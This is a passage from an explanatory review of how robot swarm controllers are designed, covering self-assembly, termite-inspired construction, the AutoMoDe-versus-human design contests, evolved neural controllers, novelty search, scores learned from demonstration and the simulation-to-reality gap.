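5. It checked these coordinates against the picture. Once inside the shape, it kept following the edge until it was about to leave the shape again, or was next to a stopped robot with the same number, and there it stopped for good.

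The robots filled the shape in layers. The designers proved that the algorithm works for any shape without holes, with some restrictions, but the proof could not cover everything that happens when a thousand cheap robots run for half a day. Motors failed, robots pushed each other out of place, and queues formed behind slow ones. The designers therefore added rules that let robots use their neighbours to detect faults. A robot that is trying to move while its distances to its neighbours stay the same is probably stuck, so it restarts its motors or signals to the others to go round it.

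The group built two shapes with the full swarm, each in about 12 hours, and ran 11 further trials with fewer robots. Every trial finished without human intervention. The shapes came out slightly warped, and when about 100 robots built the same rectangle ten times, they packed together differently from trial to trial.

The picture made it possible to write this program by hand because it reduces the collective goal to something each robot can check alone, namely whether its coordinates are inside the shape. XOR-AGGREGATION, the gathering task with two patches, has no equivalent check that a robot can make alone.

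### Rules compiled from a blueprint

In construction, the step from goal to rules can be automated. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes wheeled robots that climb over a structure of square bricks while they build it. The user specifies the finished structure. Before work starts, a compiler runs once and converts this design into a ground plan, which gives the planned height of the stack at each site and uses arrows to show which way robots may travel between neighbouring sites.

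The arrows have to fit what the robots can do. A robot can climb or descend only one brick at a time, and it cannot squeeze a brick between two others. The compiler tries arrows one row at a time and backtracks whenever they form a loop or leave a site that robots cannot reach or leave. In the worst case the search takes time exponential in the number of sites, though typical structures appear to compile much faster. If no valid plan exists, the compiler determines that.

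All robots then run the same program, whatever the structure. Let $h_i$ be the present height of the stack at site $i$ and $H_i$ its planned height. A robot that is carrying a brick at site 0 may build there only if

- the stack is unfinished, so $h_0 < H_0$
- every site with an arrow leading here is either higher ($h_i > h_0$) or finished ($h_i = H_i$)
- every site that an arrow leads to from here is either equally high ($h_i = h_0$) or will differ by more than one brick in the finished structure ($|H_i - H_0| > 1$), in which case robots never step between the two.

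If all three conditions hold, the robot moves to the next site and sets the brick down on the site it has just left.

For example, three sites in a row, A, B and C, might have planned heights of 1, 2 and 1, with A's brick already in place. The first robot reaches B, finds B and C both empty, moves on and leaves its brick at B. The next robot finds B unfinished and C still empty. The third condition forbids it from adding a second brick to B, because that would create a drop of two bricks that no robot could get down. It carries its brick to C instead, and only the robot after it can put the second brick on B. The robots can do this without knowing the history of the structure.

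Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these conditions will complete any structure that compiles. The proof depends partly on robots staying far enough apart that no robot's brick can change the sites another robot is checking. The order of work can therefore vary between runs without affecting the result. This deals with the main obstacle to design, the unpredictable order of the robots' encounters.

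The physical system had only 3 robots and 48 bricks. In one test, a single robot built a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours, placing 27 of 30 bricks successfully. The researchers corrected minor errors by hand and had to remove and reset the robot six times, once because it had fallen off the structure. Those failures came from dust, batteries and misread edges, which the proof does not cover. According to the Wyss Institute, nobody had yet demonstrated the algorithm in a very large swarm.

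The Kilobot and builder tasks share two features that most tasks lack. The designers could describe the finished state completely by specifying which places should be occupied. Progress is also rarely undone, since a placed brick stays where it is and a robot that has joined the shape normally does too. By contrast, a gathering swarm can lose a cluster it has already formed, and a search after a disaster has no layout that designers could specify in advance.

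### Making the swarm easier to program

Zhu and colleagues changed how the swarm is organised rather than the design method. They think the difficulty comes from flat organisation, in which all robots have equal rank, so they let the robots form a temporary hierarchy. Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two robots see each other, they compete to recruit one another, and the robot from the group with the lower quality value (a random number unless the designer defines it otherwise) joins the other as its child, along with any robots below it. Children pass sensor information up, and parents pass instructions down. The user can then program the brain as if the whole swarm were one robot that can change its shape.

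In one mission, the swarm had to choose the widest opening in a wall. A robot with information about both sides of an opening left its parent and reset its quality value according to the width. The robots then recruited one another as usual, and the group reorganised around the robot that had found the widest opening. In this and three other missions, every trial succeeded, with eight real robots (e-pucks and small quadrotors) and with up to 65 simulated ones. In larger simulations of how the hierarchy forms, all groups of up to 125 robots settled in time, but about 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots and about 20% of trials with more did not.

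This departs from the strict meaning of "swarm", because each group has a central controller at any moment, although any other robot can replace it. Bringing information together in one robot moves the hierarchy some way towards Goldman and Zilberstein's easy case of free communication. It also makes some failures more serious. When a quadrotor broke down in tests with real robots, some ground robots below it lost contact with the main group, which carried on without them.

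### How Vanilla and Chocolate build controllers

Automatic design methods for swarms were rarely compared even with each other, according to *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled test of such a method against human designers in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, and their 2015 study repeated part of it with an improved method. The two studies comprise 350 runs with 20 e-pucks on five tasks.

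The automatic methods were EvoStick, Vanilla and, in the second study, Chocolate. Vanilla and Chocolate belong to the AutoMoDe (automatic modular design) family and build finite-state machines from twelve parts that people wrote in advance. Six parts are behaviours: explore, stop, move towards the light, move away from it, move towards neighbours, and move away from them. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours: a black, grey or white floor, many neighbours, few neighbours, or chance. A machine may have up to four behaviours, each with up to four transitions to other behaviours. The program checks the conditions ten times a second.

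Francesca and colleagues give an example of a machine with two behaviours. The robot moves towards its neighbours until it detects a black floor, then stops. At each check it has a one in four chance of moving again, so a stop lasts 0.4 seconds on average. Once moving, it stops again straight away if the floor is still black, so on a black patch it creeps around slowly instead of standing still.

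Vanilla searches for a good machine by holding a race. It draws a random sample of machines and simulates them in rounds, using the same starting conditions for every machine and new conditions each round. After each round, it drops every machine that is doing significantly worse than another. This leaves more simulation time for the remaining machines, but Vanilla can return only a machine from the original sample. Chocolate works the same way, except that when a race ends, it draws a new sample concentrated around the survivors and races those, repeating this until the budget runs out. Much like EvoStick, it alternates selection and variation, but it applies them to state machines instead of network weights.

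### Five tasks, four hours

The human designers were five doctoral students with about two years of experience in swarm robotics. Each invented one task, solved a second with complete freedom, and solved a third using only Vanilla's twelve parts. They had four hours per task, starting when they received its description. When working freely, they wrote C++ and could use the internet and their own old code. In both cases they could watch the simulation and see the score, but could not try a controller on the robots.

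Vanilla and EvoStick each had 200,000 simulated runs per task, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on 400 processor cores. A person watching two-minute runs at normal speed could see at most 120 in four hours (the simulator could go faster). But the designers could see why a run went badly, while the algorithms were given only a number.

Each method produced one controller per task, and the researchers ran each controller ten times on the robots.

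| Task | Humans, Vanilla and EvoStick | Humans with ready-made parts, Vanilla and Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Humans with parts and Vanilla ahead of free humans and EvoStick | Chocolate ahead of both |
| Form a connected network that covers the largest area | Humans with parts and EvoStick ahead | Chocolate level with the humans, Vanilla behind |
| Spread over the arena but avoid black patches | All four within a few centimetres | All three within two centimetres |
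| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick clearly behind, the rest level | Chocolate best, but significantly so only against Vanilla |
| Gather on a black patch, with a light as a guide | Vanilla slightly ahead of the humans, EvoStick behind | Chocolate and Vanilla ahead of the humans |

Over all five tasks in the first study, the humans who used the ready-made parts came first and Vanilla second. The free humans and EvoStick came last, with neither ranked above the other. EvoStick beat the free humans at forming a network, but four of its ten runs on the square-and-circle task failed outright because either the square or the circle ended up with no robots on it. In the second study, Chocolate came first overall, ahead of the humans who used the ready-made parts, who again beat Vanilla.

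The overall ranking comes from a Friedman test, which uses only the order of the results, so it can show that one method tends to do better than another but not by how much. On the spreading task the differences had no practical importance, since even in the first study they were smaller than half the width of an e-puck.

### Why free hands did worse

The designers had expected to do best when they could write controllers without restrictions. These controllers scored well in simulation but performed worse on the robots, most visibly in the gathering and network tasks. The reality gap therefore affects hand-written controllers as well as evolved ones. Someone who tunes a rule against a simulator for four hours can end up relying on features of the simulator, just as an algorithm can.

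Francesca and colleagues explain the result by the bias-variance trade-off from statistics. A flexible design method can fit its training conditions closely, including their accidental features, and so does worse when conditions change. A method restricted to twelve sensible parts has less room to do this. Their results fit this account, since designs built from the parts, whether by humans or by an algorithm, transferred better than designs built without them.

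Other explanations for the result are also possible. Every designer worked freely on the first day and with the ready-made parts on the second, so the second controller may have benefited from a day's practice with the simulator, although the task was new. Skilled work had also gone into the parts. Most of the behaviours include obstacle avoidance, for example, which a designer working freely had to write or find within the four hours.

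Chocolate automatically combines pieces that experts had already made for this robot. Its results are good evidence that a search can combine such pieces better than a person given four hours. They are not evidence for evolved neural controllers, and EvoStick, the one neuroevolution method in the experiment, did no better overall than people working freely. EvoStick is the simplest such method, but the more elaborate ones performed about as poorly on real robots when Hasselmann and colleagues later tested nine neuroevolution methods against Chocolate. According to *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, ready-made parts also limit which tasks a method can solve, and somebody has to write new ones when they don't suit the task.

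### How much weight the comparison can bear

The five designers are a small sample, and all worked at IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory that developed Vanilla, EvoStick and Chocolate. They also co-wrote the papers. Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that the group does not represent swarm robotics experts in general. Some precautions reduced the risk of favouritism. The designers invented their tasks before they knew in any detail how the automatic methods worked, and the researchers did not adjust Vanilla or EvoStick for any task.

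The evidence is smaller than the number of robot runs suggests. Ten runs of one controller show how reliable that controller is, but they provide only one example of what a person or an algorithm designs in a single attempt. Each method has five such examples, one per task. On the shelter task, a different student or a second run of EvoStick could have changed the result.

Test conditions also affected the results. The second study reused the first study's controllers for Vanilla and for the humans with parts, but the robots had aged, their firmware was new, and the arena had moved. On the shelter task, Vanilla's controller had transferred well to the robots in the first study. In the second, it did significantly worse on the robots than in simulation, and significantly worse than the human controller. Francesca and colleagues had foreseen such changes, so they ran the old controllers again,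 but they left out EvoStick and the free humans. The claim that Chocolate beats people who work without restrictions therefore combines Chocolate's win over the humans with parts and their earlier win over the free humans, since Chocolate and the free humans were never tested together.

The contest rules also favoured the algorithms. Engineers with robots available would normally test a controller on them and fix it if it failed. The contest banned this, which most hurt the designers whose controllers lost performance on the robots. The tasks were also simple. Each lasted two minutes, and the score could depend only on the robots' positions and orientations. All five involved gathering on an area or covering one, with no objects to move. Four hours of design time may be enough for such tasks, but the results are weak evidence about tasks on which a team would spend months. Francesca and colleagues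 planned to study the effect of design time and to recruit designers from other laboratories.

### Shepherds and sheep

IRIDIA later repeated the contest on a problem where the designers did not know all the rules. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) simulated five "shepherd" e-pucks that had to manage ten "sheep", e-pucks with a fixed program. The robots could display coloured lights and detect each other's. Some sheep approached magenta lights, some fled from cyan ones, and some did both. Otherwise the sheep stood still unless something came very close. The shepherds had to bring the sheep together, scatter them, or drive them onto white patches, giving nine combinations of task and sheep type. Neither the people nor the algorithms received any description of the sheep's program, so they had to work out how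 the sheep reacted by running simulations.

One automatic method, Pistacchio, is a relative of Chocolate that assembles finite-state machines from parts that can show and respond to colours. The other, EvoCMY, is a version of EvoStick with 24 inputs and 8 outputs, and therefore 192 weights. Each method had 100,000 simulated runs per design and produced ten designs for each combination. Three human designers with more than a year of experience in swarm robotics used Pistacchio's parts to produce one design per combination. Garzón Ramos and Birattari tested each of these designs ten times.

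Both automatic methods did significantly better than the human designers, who did better than shepherds that wandered at random. The algorithms produced shepherds that used their lights to move the sheep. To gather sheep that fled from cyan, for instance, the shepherds circled close to the walls with cyan lights on and pushed the sheep into the middle. To drive sheep that were attracted to magenta, they showed magenta and led from the front, while moving away from the yellow lights of the sheep behind them. The human designers rarely used colour and mostly relied on getting close to the sheep, which also made the sheep move but worked less well.

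The evolved neural controller clearly outperformed people here because the sheep responded to particular colours. A search that tries thousands of combinations will find those colours, but a person who doesn't suspect that colour matters may never test them. Briefly explaining the sheep's behaviour to the participants might have removed much of the advantage. They also had to work with ready-made parts, so the study does not show what they would have written freely.

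EvoCMY and Pistacchio did not differ significantly, unlike EvoStick and Vanilla ten years earlier. But Garzón Ramos and Birattari ran everything in simulation, so EvoCMY's networks were never tested on real robots, where EvoStick's performance on the shelter task had dropped sharply.

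## What evolution finds in simulation, and what the designer must still specify

EvoCMY's shepherds worked in the simulator, which proves that such a network exists and that a search can find it. Many of the results cited for evolved neural controllers are existence proofs like this one. They don't show how often the search would succeed on another task. They can also involve a good deal of unreported human work, because the published scoring function may be the third or fourth that the researchers tried. So it also matters what the designer had to decide before the search could start.

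### Robots that gather, and robots that pull together

Two good early examples date from 2004. In *Evolving Self-Organizing Behaviors for a Swarm-bot*, Dorigo, Trianni and colleagues evolved controllers for s-bots, tracked robots that can grip one another to form a larger machine called a swarm-bot. They ran everything in simulation because too few real s-bots existed at the time.

The first task was gathering in a square arena 3 m across. Every robot emitted a steady tone that others could hear from up to 75 cm away. The network was a smaller relative of EvoStick's: eight proximity sensors, three directional microphones and a constant fed directly into the two wheels, which makes 24 weights. In each of 100 generations, the best 20 of 100 networks left five mutated copies each. The score for one trial was

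$$F = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t} D(t)\,S(t),$$

summed over only the last $W$ time steps, so that the robots had time to find one another first. $D(t)$ measures closeness. A robot counts 1 if it is about as near to the group's centre as the robots' size allows, and the value falls to 0 for a robot a metre further out. $S(t)$ measures how straight the robots drive, from 1 when a robot's wheels turn at the same speed to 0 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions.

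The task does not require driving straight, but Dorigo and colleagues added $S(t)$ to reward it because, with $D(t)$ alone, the search often settled on robots that gathered and then spun on the spot. Spinning was a local optimum, so small changes to the network lowered the score although better networks existed elsewhere. They also varied the group size between four and eight robots from trial to trial. A search can exploit a fixed group size, as it apparently did with the controller that gathered five robots but not ten.

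All 20 runs of the search produced networks that made the robots gather. Retested 200 times each, the best networks averaged between 0.37 and 0.66 out of a possible 1, slightly less than their scores during evolution. Any search that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the winners, because some of them were lucky. About half of the networks also worked well in larger groups, of up to 40 robots. With the network that scaled best, four robots followed each other in a circle, while larger groups milled about in a loose cluster. The milling made the cluster drift slowly across the arena, picking up stragglers and smaller clusters.

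For the second task, four s-bots started joined in a line, with their wheels pointing in random directions, and had to agree on a direction to move in. Each robot had a sensor for the pull that the others exerted on its body. The network connected five inputs, four for the pull and one constant, to two outputs, so it had only 10 weights. The score was the distance the group's centre moved, as a fraction of the distance one robot could cover driving straight at full speed. The best networks from the 20 runs averaged between 0.56 and 0.81.

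Once evolved, the rule is easy to describe. A robot that senses no pull drives straight. A weak pull from the left makes it turn slightly left, and a strong pull from behind makes it turn quickly. If three robots face north and one faces south, the south-facing robot senses the strongest pull and turns fastest, so the group ends up moving roughly north.

The same 10 weights also worked in situations that the score had never covered. Eight robots in a star or a flexible chain settled on a common direction, and so did groups of up to 40. When one robot hit an obstacle, the bump registered as a pull from a teammate, so the whole group turned away. Robots attached to a cylinder dragged it along. The main failure was that a group sometimes revolved around its own centre. An individual robot can barely distinguish this from driving straight, because it senses hardly any pull in either case.

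Dorigo and colleagues argued that evolution bypasses the step of breaking a group behaviour down into individual rules. Their results support this, since nobody had to work out how sharply a robot should turn for a given pull. But the choice of a pull sensor had solved part of the problem before evolution began. The robot's body mechanically adds up all the forces on it, so one reading indicates roughly where the rest of the group is heading. The sound sensors similarly simplified the gathering task. Gomes and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that gathering is easy enough for robots with directional hearing that a network without hidden neurons can do it. To make the task harder, they gave their own robots no hearing and a shorter sensing range.

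### Moving together without a reward for it

Van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing*, left the collective behaviour out of the score, whereas the score in the gathering task described it directly. They placed 14 simulated robots in an arena with a field, such as light, that grew stronger towards the middle. Each robot could measure the field only at its own position. It could also sense the distance and heading of the nearest neighbour in each of four directions, up to 2 m away. A robot without memory cannot tell from one measurement which way the field increases, so a lone robot cannot solve the task.

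The network had nine inputs and two hidden layers whose weights stayed at their random starting values. The search set only the 18 weights that led to the two outputs. The score was the average field strength under the robots,

$$F = \frac{1}{T\,G_{\max}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n(t),$$

where $G_n(t)$ is the field at robot $n$ and $G_{\max}$ its highest value anywhere. The formula has no term for staying together or moving in the same direction.

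With the best controllers, the robots alternated between pointing in all directions and moving as a group, and the average field strength rose mostly while they were aligned. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare the result to schools of fish that find dark water although no single fish can sense where it gets darker. The average best score over 30 runs was 0.46 in an arena 10 m wide, 0.39 at 30 m and 0.33 at 45 m. The best controller from the smallest arena did much worse in the larger ones, while the best from the largest arena did about equally well in all three.

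This is good evidence that a search can find a collective behaviour as a way to achieve another goal, but weaker evidence about how much the collective motion contributed. The link between alignment and rising scores comes from one controller per arena, and no control run had the neighbour sensors switched off. The inputs also included the neighbours' headings, which a robot needs to align with them.

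Simulation has since become fast enough to map such results across many conditions instead of demonstrating them once. *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* covers 3,024 simulations of 100 agents each, with different fields of view, noise levels, turning limits and neighbourhood sizes. Evolution settled within 150,000 time steps in every simulation. However, unlike real robots, the agents move on a surface without edges.

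### Who gains from an evolved behaviour

van Diggelen's robots often ran into each other, most of all in the smallest arena. The score ignored collisions, so the search had no reason to avoid them unless they kept robots away from the middle. Someone who owns the robots would see this differently, and the designers of the boat experiments in open water wrote a penalty for collisions into their score. An evolved behaviour is good for whatever the score counts and for whoever the selection rewards, which need not be the group.

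Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Ten robots foraged in an arena 3 m across with one food source and one poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, by the shade of the paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light visible to the others. A light at the food helps the others find it, but only eight robots fit around the food, so a robot that signals may be pushed away. Each robot's neural network had 10 inputs, 3 outputs (two for the tracks and one for the light) and 30 weights.

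Each simulated colony consisted of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and selection favoured either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times for 500 generations with 100 colonies, and an equal number of control runs had the blue lights disabled.

| Colony | Best colonies reproduce | Best individuals reproduce |
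|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Useful signals, better than without lights | Useful signals, better than without lights |
| Unrelated robots | Useful signals, better than without lights | Misleading signals, worse than without lights |

The pattern makes sense given which networks reproduce. A signalling robot may lose feeding time, but its network still benefits if its nine companions carry the same one. When whole colonies reproduce together, helping unrelated companions also benefits the robot's network. Helping is a disadvantage only for unrelated robots that compete as individuals, and in all 20 runs with such robots, they tended to light up far from the food.

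In 17 of the 20 runs, the robots still drove towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that in early generations the robots flashed at random, and because many of them crowded around the food, blue light helped others find it. Once robots followed the light, one that flashed away from the food could draw competitors away. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if it was no longer useful.

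The signals that evolved were useful but not always the best available. In 12 runs with identical robots under colony selection, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other 8, they lit up near the poison, and in all but one of those they avoided blue light. Robots that signalled food scored about 260 points and those that signalled poison about 197, but no run switched from one to the other in the last 200 generations. Switching would first lower the score, because a mutation that changes only the signal, or only the response to it, breaks the system.

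When all the robots share one controller and the group gets a single score, as in EvoStick, no robot gains by misleading its companions. But a group score alone does not guarantee good performance. In the control runs without lights, unrelated robots selected by colony did worst of the four combinations, probably because weak robots in a good colony reproduced along with the strong ones.

Even with identical robots and a team score, signals evolve only if the information they carry is useful. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the two simulated e-pucks a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using their signal, although this was a single run. Adding a convenient sensor can therefore remove a behaviour the designer wanted. In a larger arena without the compass, signalling became no more common across three runs, but robots whose signal referred to the food clearly outperformed those that searched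 alone.

### Scores that give no direction, and scores that mislead

Evolutionary roboticists distinguish scores that reward particular behaviours, such as driving straight, from scores that measure only the outcome, such as time at the food. Outcome scores let the search find its own solution, but the search can still fail because every early candidate scores zero (the bootstrapping problem) or because improving the score leads to a dead end (deception).

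Gomes and colleagues built a task that shows both. Five simulated robots share one charging station, which holds one robot at a time. A full battery lasts 200 seconds if the robot stands still and 100 seconds at full speed, and the trial lasts 250 seconds, so every robot has to charge at least once. Only about 1% of random networks keep even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. A score that counted only survivors would be zero for nearly all of the first generation, so Gomes and colleagues added a small term for energy:

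$$F = 0.9\,\frac{\text{survivors}}{5} + 0.1\,\bar{e},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the robots' average energy over the whole trial, as a fraction of a full battery.

The added term gave the search a fitness gradient to follow, but it could also lead to a dead end. If no robot finds the station, a group that drives at full speed scores 0.02 and a group that stands still scores 0.04. Selection therefore favours slow robots, which rarely find the station. In another dead end, one robot occupies the station until the end while the other four run out of power. This scores about 0.22, and to improve on it the robot has to learn to give up its place.

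With this score, 10 of 30 runs came close to the practical maximum of 0.98, and 10 never produced a network that reliably kept even one robot alive. Publishing only a successful run would make the task look solved. The theorems about intractability have little bearing on a case like this, where the difficulty comes from the score, not the size of the problem.

### Rewarding difference instead of success

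Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced, drops the score from selection. It rewards networks for making the group do something that it has not done before. Gomes and colleagues, who believed that they were the first to apply it to robot swarms, proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what the group did. For the charging task they used two: the fraction of robots alive at the end, and the average energy of the robots while alive.
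2. Run every network in the current generation and record its description.
3. Calculate each network's novelty, which is the average distance from its description $x$ to the $k$ most similar descriptions on record,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest description and $k$ was 15.

4. Let the most novel networks reproduce.
5. Add some descriptions to a permanent archive, so that the search does not return to behaviours it has already tried. They added each one with a probability of 2%.
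6. At the end, pick out the network with the best score on the actual task from all those that appeared along the way.

The charging task shows how selecting for novelty can avoid a trap. A group that never finds the station has a description near (0, 0.5) whether it stands still or races around, because a battery that drains steadily is on average half full while it lasts. Once many such groups are on record, another one has a novelty of almost zero, so saving energy gives no advantage. A group in which one robot occupies the station might have a description of about (0.2, 0.7), which is 0.28 away, so it reproduces. When such groups also become common, the search favours groups with two survivors.

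Novelty search with this description consistently produced networks that kept four or five robots alive, and it scored significantly higher than the search guided by $F$. It also found successful networks with fewer neurons and connections. On an ordinary gathering task with seven robots, where the score was not deceptive, the two methods performed about equally well by the end, though novelty search was ahead between roughly the fifth and fortieth generations. About 40% of the candidates in the score-based search did no gathering at all, compared with only about 10% in novelty search.

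Novelty search also found ways of gathering that the usual score penalises. In some, the robots first drove to the walls and then met there, as cockroaches do. Robots spread along the walls are further apart than robots scattered at random, so the score penalises the first step of this strategy.

The method depends heavily on the description. When Gomes and colleagues added two more numbers for the charging task, the robots' average speed and their distance from the station, the results became significantly worse. The search produced a great variety of speeds and distances in groups where at most one robot survived. Two versions that also used the score did well with all four numbers. One let a network reproduce only if its score was above a threshold that rose over time, and the other combined 75% novelty with 25% score.

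This does not seem to free the designer from specification, since the description that worked consisted of survivors and energy, the two quantities in the score. Still, the designer has less to work out. Gomes and colleagues note that the designer must know which features matter, but not how they affect success or in what order the robots have to acquire them.

A more recent method removes the hand-written description as well. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, simulated thousands of random controllers and trained a network on videos of them. Each video was cropped and rotated in two different ways, and the network learned to give both versions similar descriptions and different videos dissimilar ones. Novelty search then used these descriptions, and a clustering step returned a handful of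 typical behaviours, including gathering, dispersing and driving round in a ring. The learned descriptions distinguished behaviours more accurately than earlier hand-written ones. The controllers had only four numbers, like Gauci's, so the result concerns novelty search, not evolved networks. The method also still depends on human choices, because cropping and rotating the videos assumes that position and orientation in the picture do not matter, and someone has to look at the resulting behaviours and decide whether any of them is useful.

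### Several goals in one score

Most real tasks have more than one goal, and the designer must choose how to combine them into a score. Dorigo and colleagues multiplied closeness by straightness, so scattered robots that drive perfectly straight score zero. An equally weighted sum would give those robots half the maximum score, and a search could settle on that behaviour.

Mason and Hauert (2023), in *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms*, postponed part of the decision until after the evolution. Their simulated robots had two conflicting goals, to stay near the centre of the arena and to move fast. The network received readings from four distance sensors and, as two further inputs, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the goals. Its score was

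$$F = \sum_{(w_1,w_2)}\sum_{t}\bigl(w_2\,v_t - w_1\,d_t\bigr),$$

where $v_t$ is the robots' total speed and $d_t$ their total distance from the centre, and the first sum runs over the settings (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). One set of network weights thus had to do well under all three.

Mason and Hauert evolved a neural network with three robots. An operator could change the robots' behaviour by changing two weights, one for the centre of the arena and one for speed, without a new search. With all the weight on the centre, the robots drove there and stayed. With all the weight on speed, they circled the arena, and with equal weights they drove in smaller circles near the middle. The network also worked with five and ten robots.

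The designer still has to write both goals and choose their weights, even if the weights are equal. In this formula, equal weights make one metre of distance count as much as one metre per second of speed, and measuring distance in centimetres would shift that balance a hundredfold.

### Faults in the simulator

An evolutionary search uses whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the simulator, so the designer has to find those mistakes first. Montes-Gonzalez describes two that could have gone unnoticed. The physics program added a margin of about 1 mm around the e-puck's wheels, which made the robot 5% too fast. A hidden box under the robot slid freely in the simulator the model came from but dragged on the floor in the new one. Montes-Gonzalez fixed both before starting the evolution. Otherwise, the search would have produced controllers for a robot that moved differently from the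 real one.

Designers can check for this kind of dependence without hardware by testing the finished controller in a different simulation. Dorigo and colleagues tested theirs in a slower, more detailed model of the s-bot, whose tracks made turning less precise. Coordinated motion worked almost as well as before. Gathering became slower, especially in groups of four, where the robots relied on following one another closely.

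Mason and Hauert evolved their network in a simple program that prevented collisions, so the network never learned to deal with them. In a simulator with realistic physics, fast robots crashed, overturned and stayed that way. The researchers fixed this by reducing the maximum wheel speed from 80 to 60 radians per second.

A higher score in simulation can be a sign of a worse controller. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) moved controllers between a simulated e-puck and a simulated Mercator, a robot about three times the size with equivalent sensors, in arenas scaled to match. Over three tasks, EvoStick's networks ranked above Chocolate's finite-state machines on the robot for which each controller was designed, but below them after the move. Kegeleirs and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that EvoStick gets part of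 its high score by adapting to details of one simulated robot.

To guard against this, Mattson and colleagues made their simulated robots slightly less capable than the real ones. For instance, real robots that collide head-on cannot reliably slide past each other, so simulated robots should not be able to either. Controllers from a simulator without such adjustments were much less likely to work on the real robots.

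### Showing the goal instead of writing it

Most automatic design methods need somebody to write a formula for success. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023), in *Show me what you want*, argue that this takes a trained professional, whereas an ordinary user can show what the result should look like. Earlier attempts to teach swarms by demonstration needed robots that could already perform the behaviour, which is no help with a new one. Gharbi and colleagues asked only for the final positions of 20 e-pucks, five examples per task. Their method, Demo-Cho, then works out a score:

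1. It turns each example into a list of numbers, one for the distance $x$ from each robot to each black or white area and one for the distance from each robot to its nearest neighbour. It converts every distance to $10^{-2x/d}$, where $d$ is the width of the arena. This gives 1 at no distance, 0.1 at half the arena's width and 0.01 at the full width.
2. It runs a random controller and records the same numbers for where the robots end up.
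3. It calculates a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the examples from the controller's results. This weighted sum is the provisional score.
4. Chocolate designs a new controller for that score, using 10,000 simulated runs.
5. It adds the new controller's results to the comparison and returns to step 3, 50 times in all.

In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well on all four tasks as Chocolate and EvoStick, which used the actual formula. However, Demo-Cho used 50 times as many simulated runs, and it produces finite-state machines. EvoStick could in principle replace Chocolate in step 4, but Gharbi and colleagues did not try this.

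The learned scores can be inspected, and some are sensible. For gathering on a black patch, the largest weights went to the robots' distances from the patch, especially those of the furthest robots. For gathering in a shelter, the largest weight went to the sixth-furthest robot, perhaps because about five robots usually fail to get in. The score learned for spreading out while avoiding three black circles is more worrying. It rewarded having a robot close to each circle and hardly rewarded distance between robots. The robots still covered the arena well and, apart from two poor runs, scored satisfactorily on the original formula. But because the learned score did not reward keeping off the circles, a user who wanted that could not count on the same result in a different arena.

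Demonstration also moves some decisions to the method's designers. Gharbi and colleagues chose which distances the method measures, and they chose to consider only the robots' final positions. A user who cares about the route, the time taken or the number of collisions cannot express that with five pictures of where the robots end up.

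## Laboratory tests: moving evolved controllers from simulation to robots

Whether the designer sets the goal by formula or by example, an off-line method measures its candidates in a simulator, and a search exploits the simulator's mistakes as readily as anything else that raises the score. To estimate what this costs, write the simulated score of a controller $x$ as

$$F_{\text{sim}}(x) = F_{\text{real}}(x) + e(x),$$

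where $e(x)$ is the simulator's error for that controller. Suppose 1,000 candidates would all score 50 on real robots, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A candidate picked at random will, on average, score 50 in both places. The candidate with the highest simulated score will typically show about 82, and fall back to 50 on the robots. The simulator is right on average here, and the whole loss of 32 points comes from choosing the winner.

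Retesting the winning controller in the same simulator can reveal that its score was partly luck, but not that the score depends on the simulator's errors, because those errors are the same in every test. Hasselmann and colleagues describe the reality gap in these terms, as a kind of overfitting.

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved gaits in simulation for a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two parameters determined the whole gait, and the score was the distance walked in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot, where the results varied widely.

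Because each gait was set by only two numbers, Mouret and colleagues could map the whole range. They tested 5,500 gaits on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have a single important peak. The two maps agreed on good gaits only in one small region. A search that climbed one of the false peaks would return a gait that did very well in simulation but barely worked on the robot, even though some gaits did well in both. The false peaks came mostly from foot slippage and from gaits that kept the robot close to falling over, both of which the simulator modelled badly.

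### Better models, more noise, fewer assumptions

One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate by measuring the robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, simulated a Khepera with detailed equations for its sensors and movements, and fitted the constants to the real machine. Such measurements help, but detailed simulators run slowly, and building one can take more time than it saves.

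Another approach is to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a controller cannot depend on exact values. But when the same researchers added more noise than the real robot had, some evolved controllers used the extra noise, scored reliably in simulation and failed badly on the robot.

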